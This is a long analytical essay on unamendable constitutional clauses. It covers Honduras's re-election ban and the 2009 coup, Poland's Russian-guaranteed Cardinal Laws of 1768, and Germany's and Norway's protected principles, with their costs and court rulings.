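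Limiting presidents to a single term is not unusual in Latin America, but penalizing people for proposing to change the limit is much rarer. Portuguese politicians could campaign openly against collective ownership while the constitution made it unamendable, but a Honduran deputy who called for allowing presidents a second term risked losing his seat.

### Why the drafters distrusted presidents

Tiburcio Carías was elected president in 1932 for a four-year term but stayed in office for sixteen years. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, so in 1936 a constituent assembly wrote a new constitution. It lengthened the presidential term from four years to six, as Country Studies' *Honduras The Constitution* records, and kept Carías in office until 1943. Congress later gave him six more years. In 1963 Colonel Osvaldo López Arellano seized power days before an election, and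 another constituent assembly made him president in 1965. He took power again in 1972, and military officers governed until 1982.

Both men had used a constituent assembly to gain or keep the presidency. An ordinary ban on re-election would not have stopped them, which helps explain why the drafters of the 1982 constitution made theirs so severe. The same history also explains why many Hondurans were alarmed when a president proposed another assembly in 2009.

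### The crisis of 2009

Manuel Zelaya, a Liberal, became president in January 2006 and became an ally of Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela. In March 2009 he ordered a national consultation, which he later set for 28 June. Voters would say whether the general election that November should have a fourth ballot box, next to those for president, Congress and mayors, for a vote on calling a constituent assembly.

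A court suspended the consultation in May. Zelaya renamed it an opinion poll and went ahead with it. On 24 June he dismissed the head of the armed forces, who had refused to distribute the ballots, and the next day the Supreme Court ordered the general reinstated. Zelaya then led supporters to an air force base to collect the ballots. On 26 June a Supreme Court judge signed a warrant for his arrest on charges including treason.

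Soldiers went to Zelaya's house before dawn on 28 June, the day of the vote, and put him on a plane to Costa Rica instead of taking him to a judge. Congress met a few hours later, heard a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery, voted to remove him and swore in Roberto Micheletti, the president of Congress, in his place.

The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended Honduras a week later and readmitted it in June 2011. No foreign government recognised Micheletti during his seven months in office, according to The Tico Times' *Truth commission* (2011). The November election went ahead as scheduled, and Porfirio Lobo of the National Party won.

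### Enforcement or coup

Defenders of the removal relied on Article 239. Octavio Sánchez, a Honduran lawyer and former minister, argued that an official who proposes re-election loses office immediately, so no trial or impeachment is necessary. On this view, Zelaya was no longer president when the soldiers detained him.

This argument has several problems. Zelaya never admitted wanting to change the term limit, so somebody had to decide whether he had proposed it, and no court had done so. The text of the constitution gave Congress no power to remove a president, and it forbids the state to expel any Honduran. The army's chief lawyer, Colonel Herberth Inestroza, conceded to the *Miami Herald* within days that flying Zelaya out of the country had been a crime, though he thought the circumstances excused it.

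Lobo appointed a truth commission under Eduardo Stein, a former vice-president of Guatemala. In July 2011 it concluded that Zelaya's removal was a coup and that Congress had appointed Micheletti illegally. It also found Zelaya at fault for ignoring the Supreme Court's orders, as JURIST's *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional* (2011) reports. Zelaya denied breaking any law and said he faced no charges, though by then an amnesty and a court ruling had ended the cases against him.

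The commission thought the constitution lacked a proper procedure for removing a president and recommended creating one. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, disagreed in *Honduras* (2011), arguing that a president could already be tried. The Supreme Court could try senior officials for crimes, so prosecutors could have brought Zelaya before it. The commission's main finding, that his defiance of the courts justified prosecution but not exile, is the more convincing reading.

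### What the crisis cost

The official truth commission found that police and soldiers killed 20 people in the protests that followed (Stabroek News, *Honduran truth commission slams both sides in '09 coup*, 2011). A separate commission received 1,966 reports of abuses by state agents and armed groups under their protection between June 2009 and August 2011, and analysed 5,418 violations from them (Global Voices, 2012). The two counts are compatible because the second covers two years and much more than killings.

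The Honduran news site Revistazo puts the economic loss at 20,250 million lempiras, a little over $1 billion at the exchange rate of the time, or about 7 per cent of a year's national output. The world recession hit Honduran exports and remittances in the same year, so it is uncertain how much of the loss the coup caused. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, also counts among the costs the loss of considerable foreign aid and a rise in crime that gave the country the world's highest murder rate in 2012. But Honduras was very violent before the coup, and cocaine trafficking through Central America was growing, so little of that rise can safely be blamed on the dispute over the constitution.

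### How judges removed the ban

In December 2012 Congress dismissed four of the five justices in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber after they voted against a law to purge the police. Landau considers the dismissals illegal because the constitution's text still gave Congress no power to impeach. Congress then amended the constitution to give itself that power. The truth commission had recommended an impeachment procedure to prevent another crisis like the one in 2009, but Congress adopted it to justify the dismissals.

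Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party was president of Congress at the time, and he won the presidency in 2013. A former president and fifteen National Party deputies then asked the new chamber to rule against the ban on re-election. On 22 April 2015 the chamber struck down the criminal penalty and declared Article 239, part of Article 42 and the matching words in Article 374 inapplicable.

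The justices gave three main reasons. They held that the ban violated free expression and voters' freedom of choice, which the constitution and human rights treaties protect, and that it had outlived its purpose. They also cited the truth commission's view that making the ban unamendable may have contributed to the 2009 crisis.

The ruling's free expression argument has some merit, since a democracy should not imprison people for proposing a constitutional change. But the chamber could have struck down the penalties and left the term limit alone. Its wider reasoning reversed the logic of India's basic structure doctrine by setting aside part of the original constitution instead of protecting it, which Landau calls unprecedented. Roznai's objection to parliaments that exceed their delegated power also applies to judges. Mejía Rivera (2026) makes this objection in *La ilegitimidad de la reelección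 presidencial*, arguing that the chamber usurped the people's sovereignty.

In November 2017 Hernández ran again. His opponent, Salvador Nasralla, led by about five points with more than half the tally sheets counted, but after long interruptions in the count, Hernández won by about 1.5 points. The OAS found so many irregularities that its secretary general called for a new election, but Hernández began his second term in January 2018. The Basque research institute Hegoa describes the result as fraud. The UN human rights office reported at least 23 deaths in the protests, about as many as the truth commission counted after the coup. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hernández of conspiring to import cocaine into the United States, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in December 2025.

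### The law in 2026

The chamber's human rights argument is weaker now than in 2015. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights stated in an advisory opinion that no treaty recognises re-election as a right of its own. According to Mejía Rivera, the court considered a ban a small and justified sacrifice that helps stop one person from holding power indefinitely.

The wording of Article 239 has not changed, but Honduran politicians disagree about how much effect the 2015 ruling still has. In July 2026 Alia Kafati, a Liberal deputy, proposed a law allowing one re-election. She told La Prensa that Hernández had used the court to create a legal gap, and that Congress should close it. A day after she presented the bill, Quintero (2026), in *Alia Kafati retirará del Congreso Nacional su proyecto de ley*, reported that she would withdraw it because the constitution already made re-election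 illegal. She had withdrawn it by 28 July, blaming poor drafting, according to El Heraldo's *Alia Kafati retira proyecto de ley para regular la reelección* (2026). Nobody can be certain what the court would do if a former president applied to run in 2029.

### Whether the clause caused the coup

Some evidence suggests that the clause contributed to the crisis. In recommendations that Revistazo published, the truth commission wrote that the wording of Articles 373 and 374 seemed to rule out a full revision by a constituent assembly, because opponents could treat it as a change to unamendable articles. *After Honduras* argues that flaws in the constitution were a key condition of the crisis, and that foreign governments played them down. Zelaya's plan also fits the theory that executives try to replace constitutions that frustrate them.

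But the clause did not rule out all lawful change. Congress amended the constitution 26 times between 1984 and 2005, and most of the text was still open to amendment in 2009. Zelaya's problem was a lack of votes. An amendment needs two thirds of the 128 deputies, or 86, in two successive annual sessions. His party had 62 seats, and many of its deputies supported Micheletti. If the term limit had been amendable, Zelaya would still have lost in Congress and had the same reason to bypass it. The threshold also blocks smaller reforms. Congress's leaders left a second round of presidential voting out of a package planned for December 2026 because they lacked the 86 votes, according to La Prensa's *Congreso debatirá del 14 al 18 de diciembre paquete de reformas*.

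The timetable also gave both sides a way to avoid a confrontation. The fourth ballot box would have opened on the day voters chose Zelaya's successor, so his term would have ended in January 2010 whatever they decided about an assembly. His opponents could have waited seven months and then fought over the assembly itself. They feared that he would refuse to leave, which was understandable given the history of Carías, but he had taken no open step to stay in office.

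The penalty for proposing re-election probably did more harm than the ban on amendment. It gave Zelaya a strong reason not to say openly whether he wanted re-election, which made it hard to compromise on that point. It also let his opponents claim that he had already lost his office. Other causes mattered too. In the foreword to the Comisión de la Verdad y la Reconciliación's *Testimonios. Para que los hechos no se repitan* (2011), Stein blames a chain of economic, social, political and legal failures that had built up over years.

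Only the harm from the added risk of breakdown should be attributed to the clause. If an ordinary two-thirds rule, with no penalty for proposing a change, would have made the coup a quarter less likely, the clause would account for about 5 billion of the 20 billion lempiras and, on average, five of the 20 deaths. The one-quarter figure is only an illustration, but the clause's true share is probably well below the whole.

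### Courts, and what term limits prevent

The claim that the ban failed because courts could be captured is stronger. Congress replaced the justices, and the new ones removed the ban less than three years later. The National Party had nowhere near 86 deputies, so it could not have lifted even an amendable ban by itself. It was far easier to win over a chamber of five judges. Other countries have had similar disputes:

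| Country and year | Was the limit unamendable? | What the court did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, 2009 | Yes | Ruled against a referendum to keep the president for three more years | He dissolved the court and held the vote; soldiers overthrew him in 2010 |
| Colombia, 2010 | No | Blocked a referendum on a third consecutive term | President Álvaro Uribe left on schedule |
| Ecuador, 2014 | No | Let the legislature abolish term limits without a referendum | It did so in 2015; voters restored the limits in 2018 |
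| Honduras, 2015 | Yes | Stopped applying the limit | The president won a disputed second term |

Four cases cannot establish a general pattern, but they suggest that independent judges matter more than unamendable wording. Colombia's court stopped a popular president without an express eternity clause. Niger's court applied such a clause against the president, who then dissolved the court. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* argues that unamendable rules are most open to misuse in fragile democracies, which are also the most likely to adopt them.

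Even so, Honduras's ban had some success at first. Six presidents in a row left after a single term between 1986 and 2006, in a country where earlier rulers had rewritten constitutions to stay in power. Some might have left anyway, but a ban that everyone understands makes it easier for rivals inside a president's own party to insist that he go. In Nicaragua, by contrast, the Supreme Court in 2009 set aside a limit that would have prevented President Daniel Ortega from running again. He won further terms in 2011, 2016 and 2021, the last after the police had arrested his main challengers.

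Mexico has obtained much the same protection with fewer drawbacks. Since 1933 its constitution has forbidden any president to serve twice, and none has done so, though Congress and the states could amend the ban. The Mexican rule carries no penalty for suggesting a change. The risk of an amendable ban is that politicians can relax it for one person, as they did with an earlier version in 1927 so that Álvaro Obregón could return to the presidency. He won the 1928 election but was assassinated before taking office.

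A narrower permanent rule might have protected Hondurans from that danger too, though it would still have needed judges willing to apply it. The drafters could have let later amendments permit re-election, but only for people who had not yet been president when the amendment was made. A lawful amendment could then not have given Zelaya or Hernández another term, and deputies could have debated how long a president may serve without risking their jobs.

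## Poland's perpetual laws of 1768 and their Russian guarantor

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth adopted permanent laws in 1768, and Catherine the Great of Russia guaranteed them by treaty. She had troops in the country, and no Polish politician could control her, whereas Honduras's ban on re-election ended when its own judges stopped applying it. After the Poles replaced their permanent laws in 1791, Catherine invaded, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole Commonwealth among themselves.

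### How one deputy could undo a Sejm

The Commonwealth, a single state formed by Poland and Lithuania in 1569, covered about a million square kilometres and had eight to ten million people (Uruszczak 2008, *Zasady ustrojowe Rzeczypospolitej Obojga Narodów*). Only the nobles, about a tenth of the population, had full political rights. They elected the king, and their local assemblies, called dietines, sent deputies to the Sejm, or parliament.

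Under the liberum veto, or "free veto", any deputy could end a session of the Sejm by declaring his objection. This also cancelled everything the session had agreed, because all the laws of one Sejm counted as a single whole. A deputy who disliked one tax could therefore also cancel a treaty and a court reform.

The Sejm had worked by general consent for generations without giving one person that power. Lewandowska-Malec (2025) explains in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto* that deputies postponed disputed questions to the next Sejm, looked for a compromise, or passed laws that bound only the districts whose deputies agreed. In March 1652 Władysław Siciński, a Lithuanian deputy, objected to extending a session past its legal limit and walked out. According to an article in Teologia Polityczna, the speaker, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, suspended the debates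 and sent people to look for him. They didn't find him, and after almost two days Fredro closed the session with no laws passed.

Siciński had blocked only an extension of the session. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm that still had time to run, and in 1688 a Sejm collapsed before the deputies had chosen a speaker. Kucharski (2019) describes deputies who arrived with strict orders to break up the Sejm. Such orders contradicted the purpose of sending a deputy to parliament, but the deputies' objections were still valid, and after that nobody could limit the veto.

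About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. Fifty-three of them passed no laws, including 32 that deputies broke up with the veto. Most of these failures came in the later years. According to another article in Teologia Polityczna, deputies broke up 66 per cent of Sejms under King Michael (1669–73), 50 per cent under John III (1674–96) and 40 per cent under Augustus II (1697–1733). Under Augustus III (1733–63), only the Sejm of 1736 passed any laws.

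Very few deputies had to be willing to use the veto for it to do this much damage. Suppose that a Sejm has 180 deputies and that each, independently, has a 0.4 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is

$$0.996^{180} \approx 0.49$$

so the veto would break up about half of all sessions. In practice deputies rarely acted independently, and the most powerful factions were usually behind the objection. Foreign courts soon noticed how cheap the method was. To block a law under majority rule, an ambassador would have had to buy up to 90 votes. Under the veto he needed one.

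### The neighbours' treaties and the first reforms

Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the veto long before the Poles accepted any guarantee. Kordel's *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72* traces the policy to a declaration the two courts signed at Potsdam in February 1720. They promised to preserve the "noble liberties", by which they mainly meant the veto, the free election of kings and the small army. A Sejm held under Russian pressure in 1717 had limited the army to 24,000 men and provided money for little more than half of them. Later treaties repeated the promise, and a secret article of April 1764 committed both powers to use force if anyone tried to change the Polish political system.

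In May 1764, between two reigns, the reformer Andrzej Zamoyski urged the Sejm to abolish the liberum veto and decide by majority, in a speech that Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* calls famous. The deputies did not abolish the veto, but they introduced majority voting in the dietines and on many economic questions. That September the nobles elected Catherine's candidate, Stanisław August Poniatowski, as king, and he also proved to be a reformer. When his supporters tried in 1766 to let a majority decide on taxes, Russia and Prussia made them back down.

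### What the Cardinal Laws made permanent

In 1767 the Russian ambassador, Nikolai Repnin, sponsored leagues of discontented nobles, one Catholic and two made up of Protestants and Orthodox Christians. Many of the Catholics hoped that Russia would depose the king and undo his reforms. A new Sejm then delegated its lawmaking to a few dozen trusted men, who met at Repnin's residence. The Sejm kept only the right to approve the result. When opponents threatened to break up the Sejm, Repnin had four of them, including two bishops, seized and sent to Russia.

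The delegation produced the Cardinal Laws of 1768. They confirmed the veto, the free election of kings, the nobles' right to renounce obedience to the king, their exclusive right to own land and hold public office, and serfdom. *Prawa kardynalne i konfederacja barska*, a Polish state teaching resource, describes them as unchangeable principles of government, which Russia guaranteed. Other important matters already required a unanimous vote of the Sejm, so permanence meant that even a unanimous Sejm could not change a cardinal law.

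| Matter | Who could decide it after 1768 |
|---|---|
| Cardinal laws | Nobody in the Commonwealth |
| Other important matters, such as taxes and the size of the army | The Sejm, unanimously |
| Lesser economic matters | The Sejm, by majority |
| Business of the dietines | Each dietine, by majority |
| Important matters when the deputies had formed a confederation | The Sejm, by majority |

A confederation was a sworn league that nobles could form in an emergency, and it decided by majority. Russia left this exception open in case the Commonwealth became a useful ally.

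A perpetual treaty between the two countries completed the arrangement in February 1768. Its fourth article put the Polish constitution under Russia's guarantee. Kordel concludes that any political reform now needed St Petersburg's prior approval. The perpetual laws could still be changed, but in effect a foreign ruler held the power to change them. In 1775, for example, a Sejm supervised by the three neighbours restricted the free election of kings by excluding foreigners and the previous king's sons and grandsons.

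The settlement also included some good reforms. The Cardinal Laws ended the lords' power of life and death over their serfs and, as Uruszczak notes, established equal punishment for the same crime. The same Sejm gave political rights to Protestants and Orthodox Christians. But because a foreign army had imposed these reforms, opponents could attack toleration and Russian control together. Hegedüs, in *Einleitung*, quotes Michał Czartoryski, the king's uncle, who suggested in July 1768 that the Protestants should tell Catherine "we have too much protection", and that if her sun kept shining so strongly it would burn them.

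### From revolt to partition

Nobles rebelled at Bar, in what is now Ukraine, in early 1768, calling for the defence of faith and liberty. They fought Russian troops for four years, and the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia in October 1768. Catherine had preferred to control the whole Commonwealth rather than share it. By Kordel's account, she decided in 1770 on a partition, partly to punish the king for refusing to help her against the rebels and partly to ease her disputes with Prussia and Austria over the Balkans.

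In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took 211,000 square kilometres of Poland, nearly a third of the country, with about 4.5 million people. Russia had promised in the 1768 treaty to protect Poland's territory as well as its constitution. It broke the territorial promise within five years but went on enforcing the constitutional guarantee, which Prussia and Austria joined in 1775. Russia and Prussia had been blocking Polish reform for half a century, but they justified the partition by citing the country's deep-rooted "anarchy".

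The exception for confederations later gave the Poles a way to change the perpetual laws. In 1788 Catherine, again at war with the Ottomans, allowed a confederated Sejm because the king had offered her an alliance. Its deputies could vote by majority, and they soon turned against Russia. On 3 May 1791, with many opponents away, they adopted a new constitution that abolished the veto and confederations and made the throne hereditary after Stanisław August's death. The drafters provided for a special Sejm to revise the constitution every 25 years instead of making it permanent. This was a milder version of the expiry date Jefferson had proposed to Madison less than two years earlier.

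A group of magnates, the largest landowners, went to St Petersburg and asked Catherine to restore the old laws. Repnin had deported one of their leaders, Seweryn Rzewuski, in 1767 for opposing Russia. In May 1792, with the Ottoman war over, nearly 100,000 Russian soldiers invaded. Prussia had signed a defensive alliance with the Commonwealth in 1790 but refused to help, and the king surrendered in July.

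Russia and Prussia agreed on a second partition in January 1793. A Sejm at Grodno approved it that autumn while Russian troops surrounded the building. Asked to accept Prussia's share, the deputies sat in silence for hours, until the speaker declared that silence meant consent. The same Sejm restored the Cardinal Laws. Tadeusz Kościuszko led a national uprising in 1794, and after its defeat Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest of the country in 1795. The perpetual laws had lasted 27 years, with an interruption, and ended only because the Polish state ceased to exist.

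### An enforcer with its own interests

In the other countries, there was some way out of an unwanted permanent rule. Portugal's deputies deleted theirs, and on Roznai's theory a people can always replace its constitution. In most countries, that possibility limits the harm an obsolete clause can do. The Poles replaced their constitution in 1791, with the king's support and without a civil war, but the new one failed because Russia treated it as a breach of its guarantee of the 1768 laws and invaded.

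Russia enforced the rules because they kept a neighbour weak, not out of attachment to Polish liberty. It therefore had more reason to enforce the veto as the veto did more harm to Poland. A domestic court may also enforce a bad rule, out of duty or habit, but its judges live in the country the rule damages. An outside guarantor that gains from the damage has no reason to stop enforcing the rule, and this would matter just as much if the guarantor were an AI system.

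Outside enforcement could fail, though. Russia and Prussia had also agreed to uphold Sweden's constitution, which kept the Swedish king weak. In August 1772 Gustav III overthrew it in a bloodless coup while Russian armies were tied down in Poland and in a war with the Ottomans, and Catherine did nothing effective to reverse it. The sea also separated Sweden from most of Russia's army. The Poles acted while Russia was again at war with the Ottomans, but Catherine made peace eight months later and could then turn on Poland.

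### How much the veto explains

Władysław Konopczyński's 1918 history of the veto condemned it as a constitutional anomaly and an anachronistic curiosity. A French translation spread his view abroad, according to *Funkcjonowanie sejmu w dawnej Rzeczypospolitej*, and generations of Polish schoolchildren learned that the veto had destroyed their country.

Later historians have proposed other causes. Michał Dankowski blames the nobles' lack of political awareness rather than the veto or the constitution. Lewandowska-Malec finds his criticism of the nobles too harsh and his study of the institution too shallow. She puts more weight on exhausting wars, which she says kings entered for the sake of their dynasties.

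Rivalry among the magnates also mattered. Uruszczak calls the Commonwealth a magnate oligarchy from 1669, the year a deputy first broke up a Sejm early. No faction was strong enough to govern alone, but the veto let each one easily block the others. Without it they might have blocked one another by other means, though probably with more difficulty.

It is most plausible to blame the veto for much of the weakness that had built up in Poland by 1763, and Russia for most of what happened afterwards. Poland's neighbours would hardly have spent fifty years renewing their promises to preserve the veto if it had made no difference. The case for blaming the neighbours rests mainly on 1792, when Poland lost even though the veto was already gone. But its army was small partly because the Sejm had passed almost nothing in the thirty years before 1764.

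The veto had serious defenders in its own time. Czapliński asks whether nobles kept to unanimity out of inexperience and narrow-mindedness or for substantial reasons. Fredro, the speaker who had waited for Siciński in 1652, argued in a 1660 book that the right to object let a minority defend the constitution against a reckless majority. The royal court was preparing major reforms at the time, and kings in much of Europe were ruling with ever fewer limits. Unanimity did help the nobles restrain their kings and preserve a degree of religious toleration unusual for the age.

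These liberties were real, though serfs had no share in them, and most were older than the veto. Before 1652, Polish nobles already elected their kings and had legal protection against arbitrary arrest, while the Sejm worked by persuasion and did not let one deputy destroy a whole session's laws. This history supports requiring broad consent for major changes much more than it supports letting one person block every change.

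## General principles beyond amendment in Norway and Germany

Norway and Germany protect broad principles from amendment, whereas Poland's permanent laws protected specific rules such as the veto. Norway's clause appears to have done little harm, mainly because nobody enforces it. An active constitutional court enforces Germany's clause, which has done more harm than it first appears.

### Norway's spirit clause

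In the spring of 1814, just after Denmark ceded Norway to Sweden, 112 delegates met at Eidsvoll to write a constitution before Sweden could take control. Their amendment article, now Article 121, forbids amendments that "contradict the principles embodied in this Constitution" or alter its "spirit", but it does not list those principles.

Amending everything else is fairly easy. A member of the Storting (Norway's parliament) or the government submits a proposal during the first three years of a four-year term. After the next election, the new Storting accepts or rejects it without changing its wording. Two thirds of the members voting must accept it, and two thirds of all 169 members must be present, so 76 votes could in theory be enough. Stortinget's *Rapport fra Utvalget til å utrede prosedyren for grunnlovsendringer*, a committee's review of the procedure, gives these figures and counts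 more than 320 amendments by September 2023. The United States has passed 27 in a slightly longer period.

Ginsburg and Melton's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), which Norway's foreign ministry funded for the bicentenary, suggests that this flexibility may be the main reason the constitution has survived. But the number of amendments exaggerates how much has changed. Langford and Berge's *Norway's Constitution in a Comparative Perspective* (2019) points out that the constitution regulates elections in such detail that even changing the number of representatives requires an amendment.

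Some of the amendments changed fundamental parts of the constitution. The constitution of 1814 made Lutheranism the state religion and barred Jews and Jesuits from the country. The Storting admitted Jews in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956. In 2012 it loosened the tie between church and state and ended the rule that half the cabinet must be Lutheran. A strict court could have called the country's Lutheran character one of the constitution's principles and blocked all three changes. The two-thirds rule did delay the admission of Jews, since a majority of the Storting voted for it in 1842 but fell short of two-thirds.

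### Whether the clause has blocked anything

Ojanen (2019), in *Constitutional Unamendability in the Nordic Countries*, reports that in the nineteenth century the clause led politicians to reword some proposals and occasionally stopped one. It is hard, though, to find a case where the clause alone decided the outcome. In 1821 King Carl Johan proposed amendments to strengthen the crown against the Storting, which firmly rejected them in 1824. He would have needed two thirds of its votes even without the clause.

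The Storting later changed the system of government far more than the king had tried to. The delegates of 1814 had kept ministers out of parliament and made them answerable to the king. When the king vetoed an amendment that would let ministers attend parliament, the Storting impeached his cabinet. The verdict of 1884 established that constitutional amendments did not need his consent. Norway then moved towards parliamentary government, arguably the clearest change to the spirit of its constitution.

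In 1923 the Storting's constitutional committee called the spirit clause more a pious wish than a binding command. The Storting describes it as a source of political arguments rather than a legal limit, and thinks courts probably cannot review amendments against it. In 1991, judges rejected the only such challenge because the person who brought it had no standing to sue.

The protected principles can also change when parliament amends other articles. Smith (2011), in *Old and Protected?*, gives the monarchy as an example. In 1814 a king with real power was arguably part of the constitution's spirit, but later amendments have removed so much of that power that the principle may no longer be as well protected. In February 2026 the Storting voted against replacing the monarchy with a republic. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Grunnlovsforslag*, the committee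 members who opposed the change cited the monarchy's long tradition and a poll in which 73 per cent of Norwegians wanted to keep it, but did not argue that the spirit clause forbade a republic.

The clause has therefore harmed Norwegians very little, but it is hard to identify much that it has protected. Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland have no such clause and are also stable democracies. Sweden has made more than 200 changes to its constitutional laws since 1974. Smith takes a more favourable view, suggesting that the clause may have helped the constitution develop smoothly. That is possible, since a vague warning against drastic change can influence politicians who already want to be moderate, though it would do much less to restrain those who do not.

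### What Germany's Article 79(3) protects

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The act got more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, but many Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers had filled the building. *Introduction* (Garlicki and Roznai, 2019) traces Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, West Germany's 1949 constitution, to the experience of that period.

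Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable. Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state and binds the government to the law. A "social" state is one that looks after its people's basic welfare.

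Germany's two chambers can amend the rest of the Basic Law by two-thirds majorities, and have passed more than sixty amending laws. Other rights, such as property and the privacy of the home, are protected from amendment only as far as dignity or another protected principle requires. The protection of federalism requires Germany to have states, but not to keep the same ones, and in 1952 three south-western states merged into one.

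The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment for violating Article 79(3). It has upheld some that seriously tested the clause.

### The surveillance rulings of 1970 and 2004

A 1968 amendment let the security services open letters and tap telephones without ever telling the people concerned. It also let parliament replace their right to go to court with review by a body that parliament appointed. In December 1970 the court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that Article 79(3) bars parliament from abandoning a principle, but lets it change how the principle applies when it has good reasons. But the court required the authorities to tell people about the surveillance once doing so would no longer endanger its purpose.

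The three dissenting judges thought this reading was far too narrow. In their view, secretly watching people and denying them a court hearing treated them as mere objects of state power, which is what the guarantee of dignity was meant to prevent.

In 1998 parliament amended the Basic Law again, so that police investigating serious crimes could bug homes. The court upheld this amendment too, by six votes to two, in March 2004. But it held that dignity protects a core of private life that the state may not enter for any reason. Police must stop listening if, for example, a suspect begins an intimate conversation with his wife, and they must delete anything they have already recorded. Most of the law that put the amendment into practice failed this test, and parliament passed a narrower one in 2005.

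In both cases, the court used interpretation to avoid either blocking a policy entirely or giving up the principle. Parliament kept most of the policies it wanted. One drawback was that the people under surveillance had less protection than the dissenters thought the Basic Law promised.

### Rulings that parliament cannot override

Counting only the amendments that judges have struck down understates how much Article 79(3) restricts lawmakers. Courts also use the protected principles to strike down ordinary laws. In most countries a large enough majority can respond by amending the constitution, as the American states did in 1913 when they authorised the income tax. German politicians cannot do this when the court rules that a law violates the guarantee of dignity itself.

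In 2006, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. Some politicians wanted to amend the Basic Law to allow such shootdowns, but the same objection would have applied to an amendment.

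Abortion is a more serious example. Langford and Berge recount that the court ruled against decriminalisation in 1975 and again in 1993, because it held that dignity required the state to criminalise unjustified abortions. The 1993 ruling let parliament exempt a woman from punishment if she had counselling and ended the pregnancy in its first twelve weeks, but such an abortion remains unlawful. Opponents of abortion consider these rulings a benefit, but for many women they are a serious burden. A parliamentary majority cannot simply override them, though the court could reverse them.

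The principles can also require the state to spend money. The court derived a right to a minimum standard of living, including some participation in social and cultural life, from the principles of human dignity and the social state. It has not fixed the amount, but in 2010 it told parliament to calculate benefits openly and realistically and to keep them up to date. Two years later it ruled that payments to asylum seekers were plainly too low, because parliament had not raised them since 1993 even though prices had risen by more than 30 per cent.

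This is close to the minimum income that a thin guarantee might promise, and unlike the fixed 3 per cent increase in Illinois pensions, it has to keep up with prices. Its disadvantage is that nobody can work out the cost from the text, because the minimum the state must pay rises with living standards. German governments have paid some form of poor relief for generations, so most of this spending would probably exist without Article 79(3), which mainly prevents a future majority from ending it.

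### The limit on European integration

The Treaty of Lisbon gave the European Union (EU) more powers. In June 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the country to ratify it, but only after parliament had strengthened its say in EU decisions. It added that Germany could not join a European federal state under the Basic Law. The German people would first have to adopt a new constitution, because Article 79(3) protects Germany's existence as a self-governing democracy, and a two-thirds majority in parliament cannot override that protection.

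Article 79(3) does not mention sovereignty. The court derived the limit from the principle of democracy, reasoning that elections to the German parliament would mean little if that parliament no longer decided anything important. That argument is reasonable, but a European federation could be democratic too. Germany's members of the federation's parliament would make decisions together with members from the other countries.

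Some of the harm falls on people who want a federal Europe, both in Germany and in other countries. Those in other countries have no vote on the German constitution, but a federation without the EU's largest member would be much less useful to them. In 2011 the court ruled on similar grounds that the German parliament may not permanently give up control of its budget. This makes it legally risky for the euro countries to guarantee one another's debts without a limit. Such guarantees would reduce interest payments for the most indebted countries but expose German taxpayers to large losses.

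So far the German limit has probably done only modest harm. In 2022 the court let Germany take part in the EU's borrowing of up to 750 billion euros for pandemic recovery, because the borrowing was limited in amount, duration and purpose. The German coalition that took office in 2021 wanted the EU to become a federal state, but most other governments showed no interest, so the German limit was not what stopped it. The limit would do much more harm if those governments changed their minds.

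Germany would then have a lawful way to replace the Basic Law. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when "a constitution freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The drafters of 1949 saw the Basic Law as temporary, for a divided country. At reunification in 1990, the East German states joined the existing constitution instead of helping to write a new one, and parliament kept Article 146 with a small change.

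Article 146 writes into the Basic Law the power that Roznai's theory gives every people, so Germans could adopt a new constitution without a revolution or a dispute about its legality. But the article does not specify who would draft the new constitution or how large a majority would have to approve it. The Lisbon judgment also left open whether a new constitution could abandon human dignity. If it could, a party that wanted to remove the Basic Law's protections might try to do so through Article 146.

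### The debt brake, a number that parliament could change

In 2009 two thirds of both chambers added a very different kind of rule, the debt brake, to the Basic Law. From 2016 it limited federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of national output, or about 15 billion euros a year at 2024 prices. It allowed more in a recession or an emergency. From 2020 the states could not borrow at all in normal times.

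A fixed limit on borrowing also implies a level of debt in the distant future. If the government borrows a share $d$ of output every year, and output grows at a yearly rate $g$ before adjusting for inflation, debt eventually settles at

$$b = \frac{d(1+g)}{g}$$

as a share of output. With $d$ at 0.35 per cent and $g$ at 3 per cent, this is about 12 per cent. With growth of 2 per cent it is about 18 per cent. German public debt was a little over 60 per cent of output in 2024. Few economists think that 12 per cent is the right level for a rich country with old bridges and railways, but the rule would have pushed debt towards it for decades, except when emergencies added more.

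Defenders such as Lars Feld, an economist who advised the finance minister Christian Lindner, emphasise that debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to below 60 per cent in 2019. Germany could then borrow heavily during the pandemic. At 2024 output, a reduction of 20 percentage points is about 870 billion euros, which saves about 22 billion euros a year in interest at a rate of 2.5 per cent. This is an upper estimate of the benefit to the budget, because steady growth and very low interest rates would have reduced the debt ratio a good deal anyway.

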